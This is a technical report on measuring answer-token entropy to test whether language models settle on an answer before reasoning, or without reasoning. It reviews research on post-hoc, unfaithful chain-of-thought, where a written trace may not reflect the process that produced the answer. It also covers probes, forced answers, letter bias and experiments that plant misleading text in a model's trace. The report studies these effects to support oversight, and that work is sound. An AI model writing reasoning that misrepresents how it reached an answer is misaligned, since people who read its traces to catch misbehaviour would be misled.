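# Using answer-token entropy to test whether a language model settled on its answer before, or without, reasoning

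## What answer-token entropy measures and what it means to have committed

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word, a single letter or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. If the prompt is an exam question with four options labelled A to D, the model computes a probability for each of those letters at the point where the answer is due. Answer-token entropy summarises how spread out these probabilities are in a single number, which is low when almost all the probability is on one answer and high when several answers share it.

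Answer-token entropy is useful because many models write out reasoning before they answer, and people read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour or judge whether to trust the answer. If the probabilities heavily favoured one answer before the reasoning began and still favoured it afterwards, the reasoning may have had little effect on the answer. If they started out even and shifted towards one answer partway through, the reasoning probably had some effect.

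### From prompt to probabilities

At each position in the text the model builds a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A last matrix multiplication converts the hidden state at the final position into one score per vocabulary token. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, a step that *Lapras* (2026), a paper on language models for time series, writes out in full:

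pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it makes them less even. Because the formula takes the exponential of the scores, modest gaps in score become large gaps in probability. With τ = 1 and only four options, an option that scores 4.6 points above each of the other three gets a probability of about 0.97.

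The text a model writes before its final answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model then computes the answer probabilities from the prompt and the trace together, so the trace can change the answer but does not necessarily do so.

An instruction-tuned model, which is fine-tuned to follow requests, typically writes a reasoning trace when the prompt asks for one ("let's think step by step"). A reasoning-trained model has gone through reinforcement learning, usually with rewards for correct final answers, and writes a trace unprompted. This trace is often long and sits between a pair of tags that separate it from the answer. Some smaller models learn to do the same by distillation, which means training on traces that a larger reasoning model wrote. A vision-language model takes an image along with the text and may be of either type. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency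 of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language reasoning models, all made by applying reinforcement learning to the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Every type of model described here ends by printing answer tokens, so the same measure applies to each.

### Entropy in bits

Claude Shannon introduced the measure in 1948, in *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, as a way to say how uncertain an outcome is when only the probabilities are known. For options with probabilities p₁ to pₙ the entropy is

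H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and with the logarithm in base 2 the unit is the bit. Take a model that gives the four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The favourite contributes 0.97 × 0.044, or about 0.043 bits, and each of the others contributes 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.066. The total is about 0.24 bits. Now take 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The four contributions are 0.529, 0.521, 0.464 and 0.332, which come to about 1.85 bits.

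Shannon entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, and it is highest, at log₂ n, when all n outcomes are equally likely. The maximum for four options is therefore 2 bits, so an entropy of 1.85 bits is close to a blind guess, even though one option is more likely than the others. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of candidates, a more intuitive measure that *Lapras* uses. It is about 1.2 for the lopsided distribution and 3.6 for the flat one.

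Both examples assume that the four letters hold all the probability. A real model also gives some probability to other tokens, so the analyst either includes those tokens or rescales the four letters' probabilities to sum to one, which gives option-restricted entropy. Each token in the reasoning trace also has an entropy, which is separate from answer-token entropy. *Don't Blink* (2026), a study of reasoning vision-language models, uses average entropy over the answer tokens and average entropy over the entire response as two distinct signals, because the course of the reasoning and the confidence at its end may carry different information.

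Two properties of the formula cause problems later in this report. First, entropy does not depend on which option is most probable. If a model put 0.97 on A before reasoning and 0.97 on B afterwards, its answer would have changed, but the entropy would be 0.24 bits both times. Second, a tie between two options can have lower entropy than a distribution with a clear leader. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 give exactly 1 bit, while 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.36 bits.

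A model has committed when its answer distribution is concentrated on the answer it will eventually give, and stays there. Low entropy alone therefore doesn't show commitment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that with more than two options, an analyst has to specify whether to judge commitment by the same answer remaining the most probable, its margin over the runner-up, or low entropy across all the options.

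### Before the reasoning, partway through, or with no reasoning at all

The test comes from research on whether models' explanations can be believed. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how much reasoning is post-hoc, meaning that the model produces it after the conclusion is fixed. They had a 175-billion-parameter model write 100 traces for each question on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each trace after every sentence, starting with an empty trace, asked for the single most likely answer, and recorded the probability of each option. Then they counted how often the cut trace led to the same answer as the full one. On three school-science tasks, the full trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time; on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. These differences had little to do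 with how much reasoning improved accuracy. On the logic test LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point, yet the answers depended on the trace more than on any task but AQuA. Later work still cuts the trace but refines the score. *LIFT* (2025), for example, measures the drop in the answer's log-probability when a step and everything after it are removed.

"The model had already decided" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

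It can mean that the model had settled before reasoning began. The best support comes from Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, who studied five small instruction-tuned models on four two-option tasks. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden state, to predict the final answer from the last token before the reasoning trace. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen run that ended in "yes" higher than one that ended in "no", so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. On the tasks of spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, the probes' AUROC was above 0.98 for every model. On logical deduction it was only 0.69 to 0.88, and this was also the task where reasoning generally improved accuracy most. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction flipped answers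 more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions, which suggests that the models use the information the probes detect.

Models may also commit to actions before reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could decode whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had produced any reasoning tokens.

A good probe is weaker evidence of commitment than a concentrated answer distribution. AUROC depends only on ranking, so a model that leans 55 to 45 in the right direction every time would score a perfect 1, even though its entropy would be near the maximum for two options.

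A model may also settle on its answer partway through the trace. The usual test is a forced answer, which means stopping the trace, making the model answer at once, and reading the probabilities. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU-Redux, where exam questions mostly require recall, forced answers matched the eventual answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the match began near chance and improved gradually. The same model can therefore settle at the start of the trace on one question and far into it on another.

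In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence that produced the largest jump in confidence and found it, on average, closer to the middle of the trace than to its end. They wanted cases where reasoning had improved the output, so they excluded every trace where the model already answered correctly without reasoning. Their result therefore describes when models settle if reasoning helps, and can't show how often they settle beforehand. They also found many confident guesses that did not last. In maths traces, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS put an average probability of 0.69 on answers it later dropped. A single low-entropy reading in the middle of a trace could therefore reflect a temporary guess.

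Hidden-state probes have a further problem in the middle of a trace, where the model keeps naming candidate answers. The answer a probe reads may be only the candidate the model is about to name. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested probes on a synthetic puzzle just before the model named a wrong candidate. A probe trained to read the upcoming candidate was right 97% of the time, while one trained to read the final answer was right 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. They also found the reverse with a different model, task and probe, where the final answer was much easier to read, and they could not explain the difference. Forced answers should be less exposed to this problem because the model is asked for its answer directly, but if the trace breaks off right after the model suggests option B, the probabilities could well tilt towards B temporarily.

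Some reasoning traces do help the model reach its answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave models longer and longer openings of correct solutions to grade-school maths problems and asked for the answer after each step. The models could almost never give the answer after the early steps, but they gradually became able to as more steps were added.

The remaining possibility is that the model answered without any reasoning. This differs from settling early because there is no reasoning trace for the answer to precede. It can arise on its own during training. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model by reinforcement learning on an arithmetic game, and at some points in training it skipped the working and printed only the final equation. When they instructed it to write out its reasoning, it solved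 59 of 100 problems, while a version that had kept writing out its reasoning solved 98.

An experimenter can also prevent the model from reasoning in writing. Zhao and colleagues did this by inserting a ready-made trace containing only a remark that the final answer should follow. Such a suppressed-reasoning condition shows what the model answers without written reasoning, but not what happened in the run where it could reason in writing. A model may answer C without a trace and, when given the chance, reach C again by working the problem through.

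### Concentrated, correct, well reasoned, caused by the trace

Answer-token entropy measures how concentrated the model's probability distribution over the answer options is. If a model reasons at length and then assigns option C a probability of 0.97, the entropy is low, but this doesn't show that C is right, that the reasoning was sound, or that the reasoning produced the answer.

Zhang and colleagues had a small model compare two sums and tracked its preference between "yes" and "no" as it wrote. In eight runs the preference settled firmly on the wrong answer, on average about 19 tokens before the model stated it. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of all the answers a calibrated model gives with probability 0.9, nine in ten are correct. AUROC, with right answers as the positive cases, instead measures how well confidence separates right answers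 from wrong ones. A model that puts 0.99 on every right answer and 0.95 on every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but if only half its answers are right, it is very overconfident. Reasoning can make overconfidence worse, since a trace that leads to C raises the probability of C whether or not C is right.

A correct answer also doesn't show that the reasoning before it is sound. Gai and colleagues had a second model audit traces for gaps, contradictions and unsupported steps. On MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning problems, 67.2% of the traces with correct answers had at least one flaw, and 18.7% of those with wrong answers had none. The exact percentages depend on how strict the auditor is. On another benchmark, a different auditing model agreed with the first in 83.8% of cases about whether a trace had any flaw.

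Testing whether the trace caused the answer requires at least two conditions, because the question is what the model would have answered without that trace, and the choice of conditions matters. When Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers flipped in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. When they substituted a trace that argued for the wrong option, more than half the answers on the anachronism task flipped in every model. Those models did not need a trace to answer but still followed a bad one, so an answer can form early and remain open to change. A trace can also affect the answer when its reasoning is poor. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a distilled medical model picked its option first and justified it afterwards, and found the opposite pattern.

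Researchers often discuss this as a question of faithfulness, a word with two senses. In the weaker sense, a trace is faithful if it agrees with the answer that follows. Zhao and colleagues use the word this way, so a model that argues for B and then prints C is unfaithful by their standard. In the stronger sense, a trace is faithful only if it reflects the process that determined the answer, and Anthropic notes that there is no specific reason why it must. A trace written to match an answer chosen in advance would pass the weaker test but could fail the stronger one. Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. For example, a model that settled on its answer at once might then write down its actual reasons. They had no independent view of the model's internal process to check a trace against, so they treated each of their tests as a way to rule out one kind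 of unfaithfulness.

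## Choosing which answer tokens to score, and how

Two people can report very different entropies for the same model and question if one scores the first token of the response and the other scores the answer line, or if one computes entropy over the whole vocabulary and the other over only A to D. Anyone comparing two conditions has to fix these choices first and use them for both, because a difference in scoring can easily look like an effect of reasoning.

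### Where to read the answer

The method that takes the least compute uses the probabilities at the first token of the response. It needs one pass through the model and no generated text, but it assumes that the model opens with its answer, and many models don't. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) describes two ways this goes wrong. A model may begin "I believe the answer is A", where the first token is "I", or "A possible answer could be C", where the first token looks like a choice of A but is only an article.

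They found that Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token was a valid option label on 9.5% of questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and on 2.4% of those from SciQ, a set of science questions. For Qwen-2-7B the figures were 85.9% and 95.7%, so how often the top first token is a valid label depends heavily on the model.

Their remedy is to write the opening of the response for the model ("Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:") and read the next token. With this prefix, Llama's most probable token was a valid label on 99.3% of MMLU questions and all SciQ questions. But the prefix doesn't always work. Phi-4-14B reached only 41.2% on MMLU, and Mistral-Nemo-12B fell from 56.5% to 53.9% on a test of social reasoning. Asking for a bare label in the prompt was even less dependable. On the easier part of ARC, another science exam, the request cut Llama's accuracy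 from 90.2% to 78.7%, while the prefix raised it to 94.7%.

The stray article is harder to catch than the stray "I", because "A" is a valid label. A simple check is to let the model write one more token. A full stop or line break after "A" suggests that it is the answer, while a word like "possible" suggests that it is an article starting a sentence. When the first token and the finished text disagree, the text is probably the better guide. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that, when the two disagreed, written answers were more robust to reordering the options than first-token answers.

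If the model reasons in writing, the first token of its response belongs to the reasoning trace. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines two first-token confidence scores and warns that neither measures the probability of the answer line a model writes after reasoning. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same phrase to introduce the answer in both conditions, preceded by the reasoning trace in only one. Scalena and colleagues used "Therefore, the final answer is" followed by the opening of a box for the answer. They acknowledge that such a phrase pushes the model to answer when it might have kept reasoning.

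### All tokens or only the valid ones

Once the position is fixed, the analyst can compute entropy over the whole vocabulary or over the valid options alone. Option-restricted entropy is usually closer to what the test is about, since it ignores whether the model would rather write "B" or "The". Its weakness is that rescaling hides how little probability the options may have held. Suppose the model gives these probabilities at the answer position:

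| | A | B | C | D | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0194 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.98 |
| After rescaling to A–D | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |

The four letters together hold 2% of the probability. After their probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the distribution is identical to that of a model that puts almost all its probability on A, with an entropy of 0.24 bits, even though this model was about to write something else.

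Full-vocabulary entropy doesn't solve the problem. If the other 98% all sits on "The", the full entropy is about 0.15 bits, which is even lower, but it reflects certainty about how a sentence begins. If the 98% is spread evenly over 50 tokens, the full entropy is about 5.7 bits. The relation between the two measures is exact:

H(full) = H₂(m) + m · H(options) + (1 − m) · H(others)

Here m is the total probability of the valid options, H₂(m) is the entropy of the two-way split between valid and invalid tokens, and H(others) is the entropy among the invalid tokens. When m is 0.02, the model's preference among A to D contributes almost nothing to the full entropy. When m is close to 1, the two measures are nearly equal, so the choice between them hardly matters.

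A model's preference among the option labels can be informative even when the labels hold a tiny share of the probability. On SciQ, Llama's most probable first token was a valid label only 2.4% of the time, but the highest-ranked label was still the right answer on 97.1% of questions. Entropy is riskier to interpret in such cases, because some of the probability on "A" may reflect the English article rather than the option label. It is sensible to report m next to the option-restricted entropy. If m is 0.02 without reasoning and 0.99 with it, the answer phrase needs fixing before anyone interprets the difference in entropy.

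### Whole answers and their wordings

Single letters are convenient, but many answers take several tokens, and even a short answer has several forms. "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens, and in many vocabularies so are "B" with and without a space before it. Zhang and colleagues deal with both problems by scoring a fixed set of answers in three steps. They first compute the log-probability of each complete wording y by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

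S(y) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | text so far, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

They then add the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer a:

S(a) = log Σ exp S(y), over every wording y of a

And they normalise across the possible answers:

P(a) = exp S(a) / Σ exp S(a′), over every answer a′

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, "Yes" 0.20, "no" 0.35 and "No" 0.05. Adding the probabilities for both forms of each answer gives 0.50 for yes and 0.40 for no, or about 0.56 and 0.44 after normalising. Scoring only the lower-case forms would make the model appear to lean towards no. The total before normalising, 0.90 here, has the same role as m above and belongs in the results for the same reason.

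Some researchers divide a wording's log-probability by its number of tokens so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep the undivided sum, because it is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes exactly that wording, and probabilities of distinct wordings can be added. Dividing gives the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which isn't the probability of any outcome. Suppose the possible answers to a question are "Rome", one token with a probability of 0.30, and "New York City", three tokens with probabilities of 0.25, 0.9 and 0.9. The model would write "New York City" with a probability of about 0.20, so "Rome" scores higher by the sum. The geometric mean for "New York City" is about 0.59, so it scores higher by the average, mostly because "York" and "City" are easy to predict after "New".

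Summing tends to do the opposite, since every extra token can only lower the total. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) note in *The Cost of Reasoning*, a study of uncertainty in vision-language models, that summed probability shrinks exponentially with length. The cleanest solution is to choose wordings of similar length and form. Zhang and colleagues scored wordings that fit each task's answer line, and also scored bare labels to check how much the wording mattered. The two log-odds correlated at 0.994 or higher in every task format. They favoured the same answer at every point tested in one format but at only 88.8% of points in another, so the choice of wording can change which answer appears to lead.

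Another option is mean token entropy, which Welch and colleagues define as the full-vocabulary entropy averaged over the answer positions. If a model writes "The answer is B." in five tokens, with 1.85 bits of entropy at the letter and almost none elsewhere, the mean is 0.37 bits. The predictable phrasing makes a model that is close to guessing look nearly certain. In *Don't Blink*, the relation between this kind of average and correctness depended strongly on the model and dataset. When a single token gives the answer, it is better to score only that token.

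Reading only the first token of a longer answer can also confuse two answers that start with the same token. Scalena and colleagues give the example of a maths problem with the answer 49, which Qwen3-14B splits into "4" and "9". Partway through the trace, the model's candidate answers included 420 and 406, which also begin with "4", so a high probability for "4" might have reflected 420 rather than 49. Such collisions affected about 9% of traces on average. They were rare on multiple-choice science questions (at most 1.24% for any model), but affected 11 to 12% of traces on the MATH-500 problem set and 56.67% for Gemma-4-26B on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. Gemma often wrote its final answer as a sum, such as "21+56-7=70", which shares its first token with an intermediate guess of 21.

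Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace with a collision. This is safe for the remaining traces, but it biases the sample towards problems whose candidate answers start with different tokens. Scoring complete answers avoids dropping traces, as long as each wording includes the text that ends the answer, such as a bracket or line break. Otherwise the probability of "4" also includes the probability of 49, 420 and every other number that starts with 4.

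### Entropy, top probability or margin

The analyst then has to reduce the distribution to a number. The probability of the top answer is the easiest to explain, but it doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided. A top answer at 0.5 is tied if one other answer has the remaining 0.5, but clearly ahead if five others have 0.1 each. Entropy depends on the whole distribution, although it doesn't identify the top answer. The margin, which is the top answer's log-probability minus the runner-up's, is the most direct measure of how close the model is to changing its answer, but it excludes every answer below second place.

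With only two answers, all three carry the same information. Zhang and colleagues use the signed margin δ = S(yes) − S(no), so the probability of yes is 1/(1 + e^−δ). They count a model as committed only when the margin is at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 and an entropy of about 0.53 bits.

Rescaling doesn't change the margin, whether the letters hold 2% of the probability or 99%, because it multiplies the two probabilities being compared by the same factor. The margin also stays sensitive near certainty, where readings taken after reasoning often lie. With two answers, raising the leading answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 doubles the margin from 4.6 to 9.2, but lowers the entropy from 0.08 bits to 0.001, a change too small to see on most plots. With more than two options, it makes sense to record the leading answer and the margin alongside the entropy.

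### When the letter itself attracts probability

A model may assign more probability to the letter A, or to the first option listed, regardless of what the option says. This bias lowers the entropy even when the model has no preference about content. For example, if four options would otherwise have equal logits, adding 2 to the logit for A raises its probability to about 0.71 and lowers the entropy from 2 bits to about 1.3.

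*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) measured the effect in 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks, mostly by reading the probabilities at the first token. It asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so each option appeared once under each letter. On questions with at least three options, moving every correct answer from the worst letter to the best changed accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on average.

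They compared two ways to correct for this. One estimates how much the model favours each letter from a small sample of questions, then divides that preference out. This reduced the gap to 9.6 points, but the model's answer still changed with the option order on almost as many questions as before. The other presents each question with its options in a given order and in reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities for each option. This reduced the gap to 8.2 points and cut the number of questions with changing answers by about a third. Using both methods reduced the gap to 5.3 points. But the reversal method also raised the share of questions with a stable wrong answer by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8 points.

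Answers changed mostly on questions where the two leading options were close together. If reasoning widens that gap, letter bias will distort measurements taken without reasoning more than those taken with it, and can make a model look more settled before reasoning than it was. The bias may also be hard to detect in strong models. *Bits or permutations?* tested four commercial models and found statistically detectable position effects only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models were right so often that order could make little difference.

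In vision-language models the effect can be large. Youzhi Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, read option-restricted probabilities from seven such models. Reversing the options changed between 3.5% and 36% of answers on most datasets, and 30 to 45% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. The remedy was to average over all K rotations of the option list:

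z(i) = (1/K) Σₜ log qₜ(i)

where qₜ(i) is the probability of option i under rotation t. A softmax over the z values gives the corrected distribution. If a model's score for an option is its preference for the content plus its preference for the position, this cancels the position part exactly, which averaging the raw probabilities would not do. Real models only roughly fit that assumption. In the four Qwen models, the averaging cut the number of answers that changed on reversal by a factor of between 1.1 and 6.6, at K times the cost.

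Averaging can also lower accuracy. Every satellite image in EuroSAT comes with the same ten land-use classes in the same order, so each position always corresponds to the same class. One model's accuracy on this dataset fell by 2.8 points, though the drop was within the uncertainty once the analysis allowed for the small number of classes. Another approach asks about each option separately ("Is this option the correct answer?") and compares the yes/no scores. This removes any effect of option order, but the models lost accuracy on most datasets, including 5.8 points on MMMU, apparently because they could no longer compare the options.

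An option's letter and its position can separately bias a model's answers, and the same model can show both biases. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured the letter A on easy bird-recognition questions. On hard ones, it favoured whichever option came first, even when the labels ran from D to A.

Another check separates a preference for a position from a preference for an option's content. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed three models only the options of 400 legal questions, without the questions themselves, and placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model chose by position alone, its four accuracies would sum to one. A higher sum means that the correct option is recognisable without the question, and reordering the options cannot fix this. If a model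 returns no probabilities, its written answers can still reveal an order effect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of law-school admission questions, compared accuracy on each question before and after, and tested whether the chosen letters departed from an even split.

An analyst could avoid letters by scoring the text of each option, as *JET* (2026) does, but this brings back the length problem. Youzhi Zhang cites a medical benchmark on which accuracy rose from 0.643 to 0.954 when the researchers listed the options together and scored their labels instead of scoring each option's text in isolation, though they changed several other things at the same time. Always picking the shortest option would have scored 0.899 on that benchmark, so a score that merely favours short text could be mistaken there for evidence of knowledge.

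### Incomplete lists, temperature and units

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can read the probability of every token. A commercial service typically returns only the most probable tokens, often 20. These usually hold most of the probability. *HALT* (2026) found that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of it across 12 models. Leaving out the rest also has little effect on how responses are ranked. When *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) recomputed its entropy features for one small model from the full vocabulary, the AUROC for predicting correct answers typically changed by about 0.002. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), entropy from only the top ten tokens had a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the full entropy.

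A comparison between conditions depends on the size of the entropy as well as its rank, and here a missing tail can matter. *AdaKP* (2026) derives a ceiling on how far the full entropy can exceed the entropy of a shortened and rescaled list: H₂(ε) + ε log V, where ε is the missing probability and V the size of the vocabulary. With 5% missing and 150,000 tokens, the second term alone is about 0.6 nats and the whole ceiling about 0.8, or 1.15 bits. The real error will usually be far smaller, since the ceiling assumes that the missing 5% is spread evenly over the entire vocabulary. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) keeps the missing probability in the calculation by treating it as one extra outcome:

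H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ − p(tail) log₂ p(tail)

This never exceeds the true full-vocabulary entropy, because it counts thousands of possible tokens as one.

For option-restricted entropy, the tail matters only if a valid letter is missing from the list. Treating that letter's probability as zero would make the model look slightly more settled than it is. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) divides the leftover probability equally among the missing options, caps each share at the lowest probability of any option that did appear, and then rescales. If A, B and C have 0.90, 0.06 and 0.02, and the other 17 returned tokens hold 0.015, then D receives the remaining 0.005 before rescaling. The twentieth token's probability is a tighter cap, because a missing letter can't be more probable than the last token returned.

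Sampling settings can also distort the measured entropy. In the example of a model that adds 2 points to the letter A, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises the probability of A from 0.71 to 0.85 and cuts the entropy from 1.33 bits to 0.84, with no change in the model. Top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a set share of the total probability, can distort it more. At a setting of 0.9, it reduces a distribution of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 to a single letter, so the entropy becomes zero. *JET* therefore computes its scores without temperature rescaling or filtering. Analysts can still generate the trace at the temperature the model's developer recommends, provided they compute the answer probabilities from the unmodified scores.

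Entropy values are easy to misread if the units aren't stated. Formulas with the natural logarithm give entropy in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. *Don't Blink* uses bits and *AdaKP* uses nats. The maximum for four options is 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, so a value of 1.3 indicates a near-guess if it is in nats but a moderate preference if it is in bits. If an entropy meant to cover only those four options exceeds 2 bits, the calculation included other tokens or went wrong.

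### Models that return no probabilities

Some commercial models don't return log-probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, obtained the top 20 log-probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but reported that Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did not support the feature. These models are now old, and providers can add or withdraw access at any time, so anyone planning a test should check the provider's current documentation and then send a trial request to confirm that the returned values cover the answer tokens. The trial should have reasoning switched on, because OpenAI returned probabilities for GPT-4o but not for its reasoning model o3-mini. DeepSeek R1 was restricted only through the service. Its weights are open, so anyone with the hardware to run it can read its probabilities directly.

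If probabilities are unavailable, an analyst can sample the same question many times and compute entropy from how often each answer appears. This also suits long or open answers, whose possible wordings can't all be listed in advance. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" need to count as one answer, and semantic entropy is the standard way to do this. Welch and colleagues describe the method as sampling several responses, grouping those with the same meaning by using a separate language model to judge whether they imply one another, and computing the entropy over the groups. If six of ten responses mean Paris, three Lyon and one Marseille, the entropy is about 1.30 bits.

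The grouping step is essential because entropy computed without it can miss disagreement between samples. Welch and colleagues also describe a sampled sequence entropy, which averages the negative log-probabilities of the sampled answers without comparing the answers. If five of ten samples with reasoning conclude X and five conclude Y, each giving its own answer a probability of 0.99, sequence entropy is about 0.01 bits, because every answer is nearly certain given the reasoning before it. Semantic entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible for two answers, and agreement across samples is only 50%.

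Sampling is coarser than reading probabilities. The entropy of ten responses can't exceed 3.3 bits, and an answer with a true probability of 3% usually won't appear among them. The separate model may also group answers wrongly, for instance by merging "about 40" with "42". If each response has its own trace, the entropy also reflects the variety of routes the reasoning could take, so it doesn't show how settled the model was within any one trace. To learn what the model would answer before reasoning, the analyst has to suppress the trace and sample short answers. To learn what it would answer partway through a trace, the analyst has to cut the trace at that point and sample many short answers from there.

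## Building the conditions to compare, and what each result would mean

To test whether a reasoning trace affected the answer, an analyst keeps the question and the answer position the same and changes the text before the answer. Published tests mostly use the six conditions below.

| Condition | Text before the answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reasoning | The question, then a trace that the model writes and finishes | The reference for the other conditions |
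| Direct answer | The question with a request for the answer alone | What the model answers when the prompt asks for no reasoning |
| Empty or uninformative trace | The question, then a ready-made trace with nothing useful in it | What the model answers in its usual layout but without reasoning |
| Misleading start to the trace | The question, then opening sentences that point to a wrong answer | Whether the answer follows text inside the trace |
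| Misleading caption or hint | A false statement in the prompt, alongside the question | Whether the answer follows text outside the trace |
| Correction added | Either misleading text, followed by words such as "but I think" | Whether the model can still recover its usual answer |

### Normal reasoning and direct answers

In the normal condition, the model writes its own trace and the analyst adds only the phrase that introduces the answer. The main risk is that a token limit cuts the trace short. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), which tested a model on a puzzle about getting to a car wash, first used a limit of 1,024 tokens. At that limit, 35 runs had no answer to score, and 31 of those had hit the limit mid-trace. Reasoning seemed to help, because the model settled on the wrong plan in only 45 to 95% of runs, depending on the condition. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no trace reached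 the limit, the range rose to 85 to 100%, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

Many models reason in writing even when the prompt tells them not to, which makes a direct answer hard to obtain. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer, without any working. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, 43% of answers still ran past 16 tokens. When a stricter prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", about a third of answers were still that long. Of the long answers to the original prompt, 63% contained a step of reasoning, while at most 1% of short answers did on any benchmark, so counting long answers is an easy way to detect the problem. The problem was also worse on harder questions, where reasoning is most likely to matter, so it can make the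 direct-answer and reasoning conditions look more alike than they are.

Switching off a model's built-in reasoning mode doesn't guarantee a direct answer either. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the mode off still reasoned explicitly in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Across models, adding the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning" cut the share of multiple-choice responses with visible reasoning from 46% to 5%, but 62% of responses to open-ended questions still had some.

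Writing the opening of the reply, as Cappelletti and colleagues did, is more reliable because reading the very next token leaves no room for written reasoning. Not every provider allows this. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default and reject requests to turn reasoning off. If analysts can't write the start of the reply for those models, they can only ask for a direct answer, and should check how often the model gives one.

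### Empty and uninformative traces

Reasoning-trained models nearly always write a trace before answering, so a direct answer also changes the layout of the response. To keep the layout, the analyst can use an empty trace, writing the opening and closing trace markers with nothing between them, then adding the answer phrase and reading the answer-token probabilities.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) closes the trace before any reasoning, then again after each step of a real trace. It uses the same answer phrase every time for a given task, so the first reading differs from the later ones only in how much reasoning comes before it. Boppana and colleagues closed DeepSeek-R1's trace and opened a data field named "answer", leaving the model exactly one token to fill in. The method also takes little compute. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), Sarfati,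 Tiwari and colleagues needed a single pass per question to read a forecasting model's answer and confidence before it reasoned.

Zhao and colleagues filled the trace with "Okay let's see. This should be the final answer." This filler looks more like a real trace than a blank does, but mentioning a final answer could itself sharpen or flatten the answer distribution. An analyst can check for this by comparing the entropy with that from a blank trace, or from the ellipsis that Cox and colleagues used.

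### Misleading text, with and without a correction

Zhao and colleagues built misleading text by picking a wrong option at random for each question and inserting it into a template. For a question about how many chairs were in an image, the wrong option was five. In the trace version, the model's reasoning began with a restatement of the question and the sentence "The image provided displays that there are five chairs," and the model continued from there. In the caption version, the prompt included "This is an image with five chairs."

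The caption and the false sentence in the trace name the same wrong answer, so comparing them mostly shows whether the position of the text matters. They also need different interpretations, because the caption comes from the user and it can be reasonable to give it some weight, while the false sentence appears to be the model's own earlier work. For a question without an image, a hint in the prompt ("a colleague thinks the answer is C") can replace the caption.

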